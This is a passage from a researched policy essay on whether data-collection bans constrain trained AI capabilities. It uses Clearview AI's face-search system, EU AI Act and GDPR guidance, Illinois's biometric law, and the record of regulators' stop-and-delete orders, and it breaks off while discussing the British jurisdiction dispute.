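# Can data-collection bans constrain AI capabilities that are already trained and deployed?

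## What does a data-collection ban act on, and where does the capability sit?

A data-collection ban is a law, or an order from a court or regulator, that forbids gathering certain data or gathering it in a certain way. The best-known one in artificial intelligence is Article 5(1)(e) of the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases" through untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or closed-circuit television, in the wording of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Untargeted scraping means automatically copying as much material as possible without targeting particular people.

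A data-collection ban prohibits an activity, but people usually fear a capability, meaning something a system can do for its user, such as identifying a stranger from a single photograph. A company may have scraped data for years before a ban takes effect, and by then it has trained its models, filled its databases and signed up customers. Whether the ban still constrains anything depends on which part of the finished system provides the capability and whether that part still needs the prohibited collection. Face search is a good first example because its parts are separate and a tribunal has described one such system in detail.

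### From web page to search result

The system belongs to Clearview AI, an American company that copies face photographs from the public internet and sells police forces and security agencies a service for searching them. The fullest public account of how it works is in the First-tier Tribunal's *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023), a British ruling on Clearview's appeal against a fine. The evidence came from Clearview's general counsel, a lawyer with no qualifications in computing, so the account is probably reliable about the system's layout but short on engineering detail. The Upper Tribunal set that ruling aside in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), but it did so on a point of law about the regulator's jurisdiction, and its own short description of the service agrees with the earlier one. Clearview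 has since obtained permission to appeal again, according to the British regulator's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

Clearview first collects images with crawlers, programs that visit web pages one after another. They copy the images they find, along with the page's address, any caption and, on social media, the profile name. Software then discards the pictures that contain no face. For each remaining face, a matching model computes a face embedding (the tribunal calls it a "vector"), a list of numbers designed to be similar for two images of the same person. Clearview stores the photographs with a cloud provider, the embeddings in its own database, and the addresses and captions in another, and links all three with a shared identifier. Together they form the reference database, which the system compares with each new photo.

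To search, a customer uploads a photo. The model turns it into an embedding, and the system looks for stored embeddings close to it. The customer sees up to 120 thumbnails in order of similarity, each with a link to the page it came from, or no results if no stored face is similar enough. The system doesn't name anyone, so the officer has to find the name on the linked page. Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, explained in ID Tech Wire's *Clearview Doesn't Know How Many Individuals Are in Its Database* that the database does not represent identities and that the company cannot count the people in it.

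### What training leaves behind

Clearview trained its matching model on a different set of images from its reference database. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, until the model does its task well on a set of examples. After that, the model works without the examples. Clearview's training set held 70 million images in 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview patent on method for scaling biometric training dataset gets US notice*. The First-tier Tribunal put the reference database at over 20 billion images in October of that year, or nearly 300 for every image in the training set. People who discuss "Clearview's data" often conflate the training set, which is used to build the model, with the reference database, which is searched for matches.

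A published method shows what sort of thing the weights are. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, trained a face-matching model on 5.8 million photos of 85,000 people. During training each of those people has a "centre", a list of 512 numbers that stands for where that person's embeddings ought to lie. For every photo, the program computes a penalty:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

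Here θ_y is the angle between the photo's embedding and the centre of the person it shows, and each θ_j is the angle to another person's centre. The constant s (64 in the paper's experiments) sets the scale. The margin m (0.5) is added to make the task harder, so that the penalty becomes small only if the embedding is clearly closer to its own centre than to any other. Training on millions of photos with this penalty pulls embeddings of the same person together and pushes those of different people apart.

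When training ends, Deng and colleagues discard the centres and keep only the network that turns a face into 512 numbers. The centres, some 43 million numbers in all, were the only part of the system with an entry for each person in the training set. The remaining network works on people who weren't in that set. The researchers removed anyone who appeared in both the training and the test photos, and even a smaller version, trained on about 10,000 people, judged correctly 99.53% of the time whether two pictures in a standard test showed the same person. The weights hold the ability to tell faces apart, but finding a particular stranger still requires that person's photograph in a reference database.

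A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, holds its skill with language and its knowledge of particular things in the same numbers, called weights. When asked for the capital of Peru, it computes the answer from those weights rather than looking it up in a stored page. Many products add a web search, but the model will answer without one. A regulator who wants one person's details removed from a face-search system can therefore point to the rows that hold them, but the same request to the maker of a language model calls for machine unlearning, the attempt to change a trained model so that it resembles one that never saw the data.

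### Deleting one part at a time

Suppose that somebody deletes a single part of each system and leaves the rest alone.

| Part deleted | Face search afterwards | Language model afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Works as before; the company loses material for retraining | Works as before; the company loses material for retraining |
| Reference database | Finds nobody until someone fills a new one; the matching skill is intact | Has none to lose |
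| Weights | Cannot process a new photo until another model takes over; the stored photos remain | Cannot answer at all |

The top row is the least intuitive and the most certain, because a trained model runs on its weights and no longer needs the training data. A company could delete every training image and its customers would notice no change the next day.

A direct test shows that Clearview's matching model works without the company's reference database. In June 2024 Clearview submitted a model to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs a standing comparison of face-recognition software. NIST tested it on its own collections of police and immigration photographs instead of Clearview's scraped ones. When searching 1.6 million people with frontal mugshots, the model failed to rank the right person first in 0.08% of cases. Any police force with a mugshot archive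 could use such a model in a similar way. Emptying the reference database would therefore stop Clearview from identifying people whose photographs it has only from the web, but the model could still match faces in other collections.

A deletion order has to name the embeddings if it is intended to remove the search capability. Under the layout the tribunal described, an order to delete "the photographs" would leave the embeddings and web addresses in place. Those would be enough to run a search and return a list of links, since the comparison uses embeddings throughout. Ekeland (2020), a lawyer who answered questions from a committee of the US Congress on Clearview's behalf, confirmed that the company keeps its embeddings on separate servers from the photos.

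Deleting the weights makes billions of stored embeddings useless, but the company still has the photographs and can embed them again with a new model. Embeddings from one model don't work with another. The First-tier Tribunal accepted that Clearview's would not transfer to any other system, and Ekeland had told Congress much the same. Re-embedding is ordinary maintenance for a face-search company. Terence Liu, who leads Clearview's machine-learning work, said in Biometric Update's *How Clearview developed its method for fast search on an above-billion scale* that with a new algorithm, "you convert all the faces in your database into embedding vectors".

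Deng and colleagues report that their larger network takes 15.4 milliseconds per face. At that speed, processing 60 billion faces would take about 29 years on one machine, or eleven days on a thousand, not counting the time to fetch and crop the pictures. Clearview wouldn't need to train the replacement model itself, because Deng and colleagues put their trained models online for anyone to download. A free model may well be less accurate than the one it replaces, especially on the blurred and angled pictures that Clearview says it trains for, but the company could still use it to identify faces until it trained something better.

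### How much room each part takes

A rough sum shows how unevenly the two halves of a face-search system divide. In February 2026 Clearview's service gave access to more than 60 billion images, according to ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026). Assume one face per image, 512 numbers per face and four bytes per number:

60,000,000,000 × 512 × 4 bytes ≈ 123 terabytes

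For the matching model, take the larger network from *ArcFace*, which has 65 million parameters (that is, weights) by the count of Xu, Guo and Xu (2021), in *MultiFace*:

65,000,000 × 4 bytes = 260 megabytes

The embeddings take up about 470,000 times as much storage as the model that makes them, and the model can be smaller still. In *PocketNet*, Boutros, Siebke and colleagues (2021) built a face-matching network of 925,632 parameters, which takes up 3.7 megabytes, about the size of one phone photo. They trained it partly on labelled faces and partly by distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the embeddings of a larger one. Its accuracy came close to that of compact networks four times its size.

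These figures are illustrative, not measured, because Clearview's real format is not public. Ekeland's letter mentions "512-points on an image", which sounds like a lawyer's description of a 512-number embedding. The model that NIST tested produces 2,048 bytes per face, the size of 512 four-byte numbers, but it may not match the model Clearview runs for its customers. Biometric Update's *Clearview’s new storage system reduces stress on CPUs for database scalability* reports that Clearview keeps its embeddings on disk and searches them with an open-source tool called Faiss. *The Faiss Library* (2024) describes ways to compress embeddings into much shorter codes, so the true total could be a fraction of 123 terabytes. The total could also be larger, because group photos hold several faces and the stated size of the collection has already risen to more than 70 billion images in Biometric Update's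 *Clearview AI*. These uncertainties are far too small to close the 470,000-to-one gap.

The large part, the photo collection, supplies coverage, meaning the people the system can find, while the small part, the matching model, supplies matching skill. Both can be copied, since even the collection's 123 terabytes fit on half a dozen big hard drives. The more useful difference is how hard each part is to replace. Anyone can download a matching model in a minute, but the collection of sixty billion photographs and their web addresses exists only because crawlers gathered it. A company that lost it would have to crawl the web again, which a scraping ban forbids. A collection ban therefore constrains coverage most, and does so far more if somebody has first deleted the existing collection, but it has very little effect on matching skill.

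### Three things a ban might achieve

A data-collection ban might constrain a capability by stopping it from growing, by removing it, or by restricting who may use the system and for what, while leaving the system intact. Much of the disagreement about whether these bans work comes from people using "constrain" in different senses.

The AI Act's wording, "create or expand", most plainly addresses growth. The First-tier Tribunal heard an estimate that Clearview's database was gaining 75 million images a day in 2022, or 27 billion a year. A complete halt to scraping on the day of that estimate would have kept those new images out but left the 20 billion already collected searchable. Stopping growth has a weaker effect on a language model, because the model takes in no new text between training runs and a ban would change its successor.

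Removing an existing capability requires a separate order covering the stored data or the model weights. Regulators have sometimes issued one. In its 2022 decision against Clearview, the Italian data-protection authority banned further collection and ordered the company to erase the data it held on people in Italy, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts. On that analysis, the AI Act's prohibition may leave a gap when a police force uses a database filled before the rule applied.

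Limits on use and limits on growth can apply to the same system at the same time. When Clearview settled a case with the American Civil Liberties Union in May 2022, it limited use by blocking customers from searching photos whose location data placed them in Illinois, and it limited growth by no longer making embeddings from newly scraped photos with Illinois metadata. Blocking a photo from search does not delete it, and only about 2% of the images in the database had location data, so the block can have covered only a small share of the faces of people in Illinois. Biometric Update reported that the settlement's limits on selling the service did not extend to the training data.

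Not every ban should be judged by whether a capability disappears. The European Commission describes the practices in Article 5 as violating fundamental rights by their nature. According to its guidelines, as quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, face scraping is objectionable because it interferes with privacy and data protection and denies people "the right to remain anonymous". If collecting the images is itself the wrong, a ban succeeds each time a company refrains from copying someone's picture, whatever older systems can still do. Anonymity is harder to protect, because someone whose photograph went into a reference database in 2019 remains findable for as long as the database runs, even if copying the picture again is banned.

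## Do the bans reach databases and models that already exist?

The European Commission interprets the AI Act's scraping ban as not covering databases that no longer grow. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does cover them, because it requires a legal justification for keeping personal data as well as for gathering it. Trained models are harder to classify, because whether the GDPR applies depends largely on whether anyone can still extract personal data from the weights.

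### The four conditions of the scraping ban

The European Commission divides Article 5(1)(e) into four conditions, and the ban applies only if all four hold:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
2. The purpose is to create or expand a facial recognition database.
3. AI tools for untargeted scraping fill the database.
4. The images come from the internet or from closed-circuit television.

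The Commission defines "database" broadly, as any collection that is organised for rapid search by a computer and can be used for face recognition, even if it is temporary or decentralised. It defines "untargeted" more narrowly. A police force that uses a crawler to find pictures of one suspect, or of a group of trafficking victims, falls outside the ban. A company can't avoid the ban by scraping one group after another until it has everybody, because the Commission considers whether the end result is functionally the same as untargeted scraping.

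A service that takes one person's picture and looks for matches on the live internet also counts as targeted, and the Commission doubts that its results would form a database. This exception is narrower than it sounds, because a service can search billions of faces quickly only if it has computed their embeddings beforehand, and a store of embeddings is a database under the Commission's definition.

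All four conditions concern filling a database. Suppose a company scraped until 1 February 2025, switched off its crawlers that night and kept selling searches. It still uses an AI system, but that system no longer creates or expands a database, so the ban does not apply. The Commission accepts this in paragraph 236 of its guidelines, where it states that older databases that AI-enabled scraping no longer enlarges, and the use of those databases, must comply with data-protection law. It adds in paragraph 237 that separate rules govern identifying someone.

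A regulator could read the ban more strictly for a company that keeps its crawlers running. If the regulator treated the crawler and the search engine as one AI system, a police officer who ran a search would be using a system that expands a database by scraping, so the ban would cover searches too. But the company could end the breach by switching off the crawler, and it would keep everything it had already collected.

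### Training sets and other exclusions

Under paragraph 234, the ban also does not cover voice recordings or other biometric data, or scraping that involves no AI. Nor does it cover collections of face images that nobody uses to recognise people, such as those for training or testing a model "where the persons are not identified". Paragraph 235 also excludes scraped faces used to build a generator of fictitious people.

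The exclusion for training sets fits an image generator better than a face-matching model. The training method that Deng and colleagues published requires a label on every picture to mark which photos show the same person. The label can be just a number, and a company could argue that a person labelled only by number is not identified. A regulator could answer that the same images become a searchable reference database as soon as someone runs a matching model over them, and that the Commission asks only whether a database can be used for recognition. The two passages are in tension, and the guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

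If the company's argument prevailed, the AI Act would let it scrape faces to improve its matching model but not add the same faces to its reference database. The ban would then limit the database's growth without affecting the model's existing or future ability to match faces.

### Old systems and old data

The Commission also writes, in paragraph 430, that the prohibitions in Article 5 apply in principle to every AI system, whether it came onto the market before or after 2 February 2025. This is consistent with the passage on existing databases. A crawler built in 2017 is not exempt just because it is old, but the pictures it copied that year are not an AI system.

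Elsewhere in the AI Act, lawmakers did give older systems special treatment. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the text as the EU amended it in July 2026:

| Rules | Treatment of older systems |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | No exemption based on age |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Apply only after a significant change in design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |
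| Duties for general-purpose models | Models marketed before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Systems marketed before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 |

The lack of an exemption for older systems in the first row does little for someone in an old face database, because of what Article 5(1)(e) prohibits. Different wording changes the result for a newer ban in the same article, which since 2 December 2026 has prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a provider breaks this rule if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, training or capabilities and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Systems already on the market get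 no exemption. In the recitals of the amending regulation, the European Union describes the duty as taking "reasonable and adequate" measures.

The maker of a two-year-old image generator therefore has to add safeguards now, regardless of how it obtained its training pictures. That prohibition covers what a system can produce, unlike the scraping ban, which covers how somebody fills a database.

### The gap, and data-protection law as the answer to it

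The Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, sees a possible legal gap concerning police. Article 5(1)(e) has no exception for law enforcement, so police may not build a new database by scraping, but they may apparently search an existing one.

The Commission says data-protection law covers this gap. In paragraph 238, it writes that no legal basis could justify untargeted scraping for face databases or the use of those databases. Police fall under the Law Enforcement Directive, the GDPR's counterpart for criminal justice. It allows them to process biometric data to identify someone only where this is strictly necessary, subject to safeguards, and authorised by EU or national law. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that untargeted scraping could meet this standard and concludes that the directive implicitly has the same effect as the AI Act.

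The Forum's two points are compatible. An old scraped database is probably unlawful for European police to use, but somebody has to establish that case by case through a test of necessity and proportionality, which the AI Act's ban does not require. The Forum also leaves open whether police in the EU may use a database created outside it, such as Clearview's.

### The power to stop processing and order erasure

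The GDPR can apply to a database filled years ago because its central concept, "processing", includes much more than collection. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, also lists storage, organisation and retrieval in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). A company that copied a photo in 2019 and still stores it is processing that photo today and needs a current justification. An authority can therefore intervene without applying a new rule to an old act.

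The same reasoning applies to anyone who takes over data that somebody else collected. An AI developer that trains on a dataset another firm scraped is, in principle, responsible for its own processing, and the EDPB expects the developer to identify a lawful basis before reusing the data.

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, an authority that finds a breach can temporarily limit data processing, ban it or order erasure. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out how this might work for AI, in rising order of severity. The authority can impose a fine or a temporary limit. It can order the company to erase the part of a dataset that it processed unlawfully. If that is not possible, it can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model built from it, or both. People whose data a company has processed unlawfully can also ask for deletion under Article 17,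 and an authority may order it without a request.

Each measure has to be proportionate. The EDPB says an authority may weigh the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the amount of personal data and the "technical and financial feasibility" of the measure. The authority may also consider whether the company could remedy the breach another way, for instance by retraining the model. National law can add to these powers. Italy's data-protection code, for example, forbids the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

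These powers suit reference databases, because the photographs and the embeddings are both personal data. But a company on another continent may not obey, as regulators found with Clearview. Before using these powers on a trained model, the authority must decide whether the model contains any personal data.

### Three cases of a model with an unlawful past

In September 2024, the Irish data-protection authority asked the EDPB what happens to a model's later operation if its developer trained it on unlawfully processed personal data. The EDPB answered that December.

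The EDPB first considered whether AI models are anonymous. It rejected the general rule some developers had hoped to establish, that a model never contains personal data because it consists only of numbers. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider every means that the developer or another person is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB then considered three scenarios.

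In the first case, the developer runs the model itself and the model still contains personal data. If an authority orders the developer to delete the unlawfully processed data, the developer can no longer use those data in the running model. Without such an order, the result is less certain. Training and operation may serve separate purposes, and the law then treats them as separate acts. The authority must then judge how far the unlawful training affects the lawfulness of operating the model. Many developers rely on "legitimate interest", a ground in the GDPR that requires a company to balance its own interest against the rights of the people concerned. The EDPB says this balance must take the unlawful training into account, but it does not say that unlawful training always outweighs the developer's interest.

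In the second scenario, another company acquires and runs the model, which still contains the personal data. This company is responsible for its own processing, and the EDPB expects it to have checked appropriately whether the developer built the model unlawfully, for example by asking where the data came from and whether they originated in a data breach. If a court or an authority has already found an infringement, the company can't claim ignorance. A published finding against one developer can therefore create legal problems for every European business that uses its model. How thorough the check must be depends on the risks, so a small firm with a low-risk application may need to do fairly little.

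The third scenario is the most favourable to existing capabilities. The developer trains the model unlawfully but anonymises it before anyone deploys it. If the developer can demonstrate this, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation and that the unlawful training should not affect it. The GDPR does apply to any new personal data the model later handles, such as a customer's question, but the earlier breach does not make that processing unlawful.

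Authorities keep some power over the anonymous model. The EDPB notes that they can still take corrective measures over the original training and the anonymisation, and it refers back to its list of measures, which includes erasing the model. An authority that ordered erasure would have to explain why destroying a model without personal data is a proportionate response to a past breach. That seems hard to justify, though the opinion does not rule it out.

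Applied to face search, the opinion treats the reference database and the matching model differently. The database consists of personal data and can't be considered anonymous. The case for calling the model anonymous is much stronger, because a method like that of Deng and colleagues leaves no entry in it for any individual. A regulator would still have to check whether anyone could reconstruct training faces from the model's weights. If nobody could, the company might be able to keep the model under the third scenario, even after losing every scraped photograph.

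### What has changed since the opinion

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in EDPS v SRB that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*). The case did not concern AI models. In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, put out for consultation in July 2026, the EDPB accepts that whether data is anonymous may vary from one entity to the next.

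This could widen the way out that the third scenario offers. A developer who still holds the training set is well placed to recognise a real person in the model's output, while a customer with access only to a chat window may have no realistic means to do so. The customer could then argue that the model is anonymous in its hands, even if not in the developer's. But the 2024 opinion counts the means available to "another person" as well as the company's own. Anyone can probe a published model, so a customer could hardly rely on its own lack of skill if others had already shown how to extract names and addresses.

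In its draft guidelines on web scraping, from the same July meeting, the EDPB addresses the technical problem more directly, writing that with current techniques personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. Under the draft, a developer that relies on legitimate interest must weigh this difficulty among the effects on people. The greater those effects, the harder the scraping is to justify, so the difficulty of deletion is a reason for caution at the start.

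The draft's demands are more modest for models that already exist. It deals in particular with sensitive data, such as health data or political opinions, that a developer has collected unintentionally. The developer should delete such data from its datasets as soon as it finds them. If they appear in the model's answers, it should immediately strengthen its output filters or restrict certain prompts. These measures suppress the data in the answers but don't remove them from the model's weights. The EDPB includes machine unlearning only as a step "in the longer term", depending on technological progress.

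Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary on a legal blog, welcomes the EDPB's candour about unlearning but objects that the board's demands do not always take account of it. The criticism has some force, because a right to erasure entitles people to more than a filter can deliver. Yet the part of the draft on sensitive data does allow for technical limits by tying the prohibition to the developer's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", a phrase the Court of Justice had used about search engines. This allowance disadvantages people whose data stay in the weights.

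### Leniency for older general-purpose models

The AI Act has a rule for older models, but it covers documentation and copyright policy, not the scraping of faces. It applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, as large language models do. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain what these providers must do.

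The European Commission (2025, para. 111) says that providers of these older models need not retrain them or make them unlearn anything if it is not possible to do so for past actions, if some information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify each such instance in their copyright policy and in the summary of training content that the Act requires.

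A developer that put a language model on sale in June 2025 but kept poor records may be unable to tell which websites had objected to the use of their text. Under paragraph 111, it can leave the model as it is and publish an explanation. A developer with complete records of what it took has a weaker excuse. The rule is understandable, because nobody can provide information that no longer exists, but it favours developers that kept poor records. The first developer could not rely on paragraph 111 for a model released that September.

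The leniency covers only duties under the AI Act, so a data-protection authority can still order erasure under the GDPR. For models that fall outside paragraph 111, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act duties since August 2026 by imposing fines, requiring changes or recalling a model from the market. The exemption will probably also matter less over time, because developers replace their commercial models quickly and few of those on sale before August 2025 are likely to have many customers two years later. Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, can stay in use for much longer.

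### Illinois regulates possession

An older American statute, Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act, imposes duties on companies simply for possessing biometric data. Like European law, it also restricts collection. A private company must inform people in writing and get their written release before it may "collect, capture, purchase, receive through trade, or otherwise obtain" their biometric identifiers. A company that buys a finished database therefore needs the same notice and releases as one that builds its own.

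Section 15 places further duties on any private company "in possession of" such data. The company must publish a written policy with a retention schedule, and must destroy the data once it has fulfilled its original purpose for collecting them or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. It may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data, and it needs consent or another listed ground to disclose them. Individuals can sue over violations for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or for their actual damages if those are higher. A court can also issue an injunction.

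The ban on profiting is the most powerful of these provisions against existing databases. It applies no matter when the company gathered the data or whether the database is still growing, so it covers a firm that stopped scraping years ago and now earns its money from searches of its old collection. The destruction deadline works less well. It was evidently written for cases like that of an employee who clocks in with a fingerprint and later leaves the job. Someone whose face a crawler copied from a holiday album has never interacted with the company, so it is hard to say when the three years begin. A company that collects faces to make them searchable can also argue that its purpose is never finished.

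The act also treats the parts of a face-search system differently. It covers scans of "face geometry", which fairly describes an embedding, but expressly excludes photographs. A company could therefore comply by destroying its embeddings while keeping the photographs. Computing new embeddings from those photographs would arguably count as a new capture and require written releases. The matching model is harder to fit under the act's definitions, because they concern data about an individual.

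The largest limit is who the act covers. It binds private entities, a term it defines to exclude state and local government agencies, and it exempts those agencies' contractors while they work for them. A company that sells face searches to an Illinois police department can therefore argue that the possession rules do not apply to that work.

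## What happened when regulators ordered Clearview AI to stop collecting and to delete?

Between 2021 and 2024, privacy regulators in eight countries ruled that Clearview AI had broken their laws. Most of them ordered the company to stop collecting the faces of people in their country and to delete the ones it held. Clearview has kept out of those markets, but no regulator is known to have confirmed a deletion, and the stated size of the database has grown about twentyfold since 2020.

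### The orders and the fines

| Country | Date | What the regulator required | Fine | Payment | Proof of deletion | Sales in the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | October 2021 | Stop collecting; destroy data on people in Australia | None | No fine to pay | None known | Police trials ended in 2020 |
| Canada | December 2021 | British Columbia: no sales, best efforts to stop collecting and to delete; similar orders in Alberta and Québec | None | No fine to pay | None known | Ended in July 2020 |
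| Italy | February 2022 | Stop collecting; delete | €20 million | None known | None known | No EU clients by late 2022 |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | Stop collecting; delete; no sales | £7.55 million | On hold during appeals | None | Police trial ended in March 2020 |
| Greece | July 2022 | Stop collecting; delete | €20 million | None known | None known | No EU clients by late 2022 |
| France | November 2021 and October 2022 | Stop collecting; delete | €20 million, then €5.2 million | None known | None known | No EU clients by late 2022 |
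| Austria | May 2023 | Delete one complainant's data; appoint an EU representative | None | No fine to pay | None known | No EU clients by late 2022 |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | End the violations, or pay up to €5.1 million more | €30.5 million | None known | None known | No EU clients by late 2022 |

The Italian authority decided on its fine in February 2022 and published the decision in March, which is why Computer Weekly dates the fine to February and the law firm Willkie (2022) dates it to March. By May 2022, *UK Information Commissioner’s Office (ICO) fines Clearview AI £7.5m*, from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, described a "trend", with deletion orders from France, Australia and Italy in about six months.

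The French authority, CNIL, went furthest in trying to enforce its order. It first ordered Clearview to comply without fining it. A year later it fined the company €20 million and threatened a penalty of €100,000 for each further day of delay. In 2023 it demanded €5.2 million in those daily penalties because Clearview had sent no proof of compliance. The Australian regulator, by contrast, announced in August 2024 that it would take no further action against the company for the time being.

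The European and British fines add up to about €105 million. Regulators have had trouble collecting because Clearview keeps nothing in Europe that they could seize. Its servers are in Virginia, and according to the *Monetary Penalty Notice* (2022) from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, it has no British employees and sends all its revenue to the United States. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. Clearview has also disputed from the start that the regulators have any authority over it. It answered the Italian decision with arguments about jurisdiction, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. On the day the British fine became public, Cuthbertson (2022) noted in *Facial recognition firm may resist order to delete data of UK residents* that the company had resisted similar orders elsewhere.

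### Market access

Clearview no longer sells in these countries, but it had usually left before the regulator issued its order. In Canada, four privacy commissioners opened a joint investigation in early 2020 after press reports that the company was marketing its service there. Clearview withdrew that July, seventeen months before British Columbia's commissioner prohibited it from selling in the province. In Britain, the police trial of its service ended in March 2020, more than two years before the order. The First-tier Tribunal never learned why the trial ended; it noted that the database might have held too few British faces to be useful to the police, but declined to speculate further.

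Investigations and bad publicity may well have driven Clearview out, and the orders then made it harder to return. Clearview argued before the Court of Appeal for British Columbia, in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), that a regulator has no continuing authority over a business that has left, since otherwise a short trial period would bind a company for ever. The judges disagreed. They cited an earlier case in which a regulator sought five-year prohibitions against people who had long stopped doing business in Québec, because of their alleged part in a share-price fraud there. They concluded that a regulator may likewise base an order about the future on what Clearview did while it was in the province. The law firm Osler reads the ruling as upholding the sales ban despite Clearview's claimed withdrawal.

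In the United States, a private lawsuit limited Clearview's sales more than any regulator did. The company's 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union permanently bars it from giving most private companies nationwide access to its face database. It also bars sales to Illinois state and local agencies, including the police, for five years. The tribunal found that Clearview had already decided in May 2020 to deactivate every user without ties to a government agency. The settlement made that decision binding, so Clearview cannot later reopen access to customers such as shops and landlords.

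Clearview kept selling to governments. At the time of the British fine, it had clients in the United States, Panama, Brazil, Mexico and the Dominican Republic, and it had offered Ukraine its service to identify Russian soldiers and the dead of both sides. The ICO took that offer as a sign that the uses could expand well beyond criminal investigation. In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection bought a year's access for about $225,000. That July, Cushing and Masnick's technology blog described US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which arrests and deports migrants, as "throwing money at Clearview AI". The orders closed several rich countries to the company, but foreign regulators cannot stop US government agencies, its most important customers, from buying.

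### The data

The company's own figures are the best evidence of what happened to the database.

| Date | Stated size | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 3 billion images | Clearview's website, as the ICO recorded it |
| Early 2022 | Over 10 billion | Clearview's website, as the ICO recorded it |
| April 2022 | Some 20 billion | Press coverage cited by the ICO |
| October 2022 | Over 20 billion | First-tier Tribunal |
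| 2023 | 30 billion | An Australian tribunal, cited by the Court of Appeal for British Columbia |
| February 2026 | More than 60 billion | ID Tech Wire |
| Latest figure | More than 70 billion | Biometric Update |

These are round numbers that Clearview uses in its marketing, and sources sometimes misreport them. The Canadian judges, for instance, date the three billion to 2017 and treat it as a count of individuals, although Clearview cannot count the individuals in its database. The upward trend is still clear. Vlačihová's 2026 Czech article *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces") treats Clearview as a test of Europe's tools for enforcing privacy rights and concludes that the test is not going well.

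If Clearview removed little, about two thirds of the 60 billion images were added after Britain ordered it to stop. From October 2022 to February 2026 the stated total rose by some 40 billion, or about 33 million a day, less than half of the 75 million a day that the tribunal heard the company had predicted. At the predicted rate, the database would have passed 110 billion images. The estimate may have been too high, or the crawlers may have been finding fewer new pictures, but nothing suggests that the orders slowed the growth.

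Technical barriers kept Clearview from collecting some faces. In 2022 its crawlers skipped Snapchat and TikTok, partly because those sites build their pages with JavaScript, which the crawlers handled badly. The crawlers also could not reach password-protected pages. Robots.txt files, which many website operators use to ask crawlers to stay away, were less effective. Clearview's own general crawler respected them, but the company also bought pictures from contractors whose crawlers ignored them. A collection ban that covered only Clearview's own crawlers would still let it buy those pictures.

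The ICO recorded in May 2022 that Clearview had removed no images from the database. The company had no retention policy setting when images would be deleted. The ICO also found no evidence that Clearview would remove a photo after its owner made the account private. For a while, people in Britain could ask the company to exclude them from future searches, but it had stopped offering this by the time of the fine.

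Individuals who tried to use their rights did no better. Computer Weekly reports that CNIL described a Frenchwoman who wrote seven letters and waited four months for a reply. Clearview then asked her for a photograph and a copy of an identity document she had already sent. It also gave people access only to data collected in the past twelve months, although it kept the data indefinitely.

### The British case

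Clearview's main defence is that European privacy law does not apply to it, and the British litigation has tested that defence more fully than any other case. The dispute dates back to the police trial of its software, in which at least five law-enforcement bodies ran 721 searches, some of them repeats, and several found matches.

On 18 May 2022 the ICO issued two notices. The first fined Clearview £7,552,800. The company had refused to disclose its turnover, so the ICO could not base the fine on it and chose an amount just below the middle of the legal range, which runs to £17.5 million. The second notice ordered Clearview to stop obtaining and using the publicly available data of UK residents and to delete what it had, according to the ICO (2022) announcement. It also barred the company from offering its database to British customers. According to Willkie, Clearview would have to assess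 the privacy risks and submit the results to the ICO before resuming any of the banned activities.

In its written answer to the ICO, Clearview disputed the regulator's jurisdiction but did not claim that it would be complying with the law if the law applied. It first denied the breaches when it appealed to the First-tier Tribunal. The tribunal considered jurisdiction first, and the dispute is still about that question.

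The GDPR, which Britain kept in a national version after leaving the EU, covers a foreign company with no office in the country if its processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people there. Clearview argues that it monitors nobody, because it supplies an internet search engine and foreign police forces do any watching. It also argues that those police forces act for sovereign states, which British law does not regulate, and that their supplier should share the exemption. The ICO replied that if the law were read this narrowly, a company could escape regulation by setting up in a country with weak privacy law and scraping the rest of the world from there.

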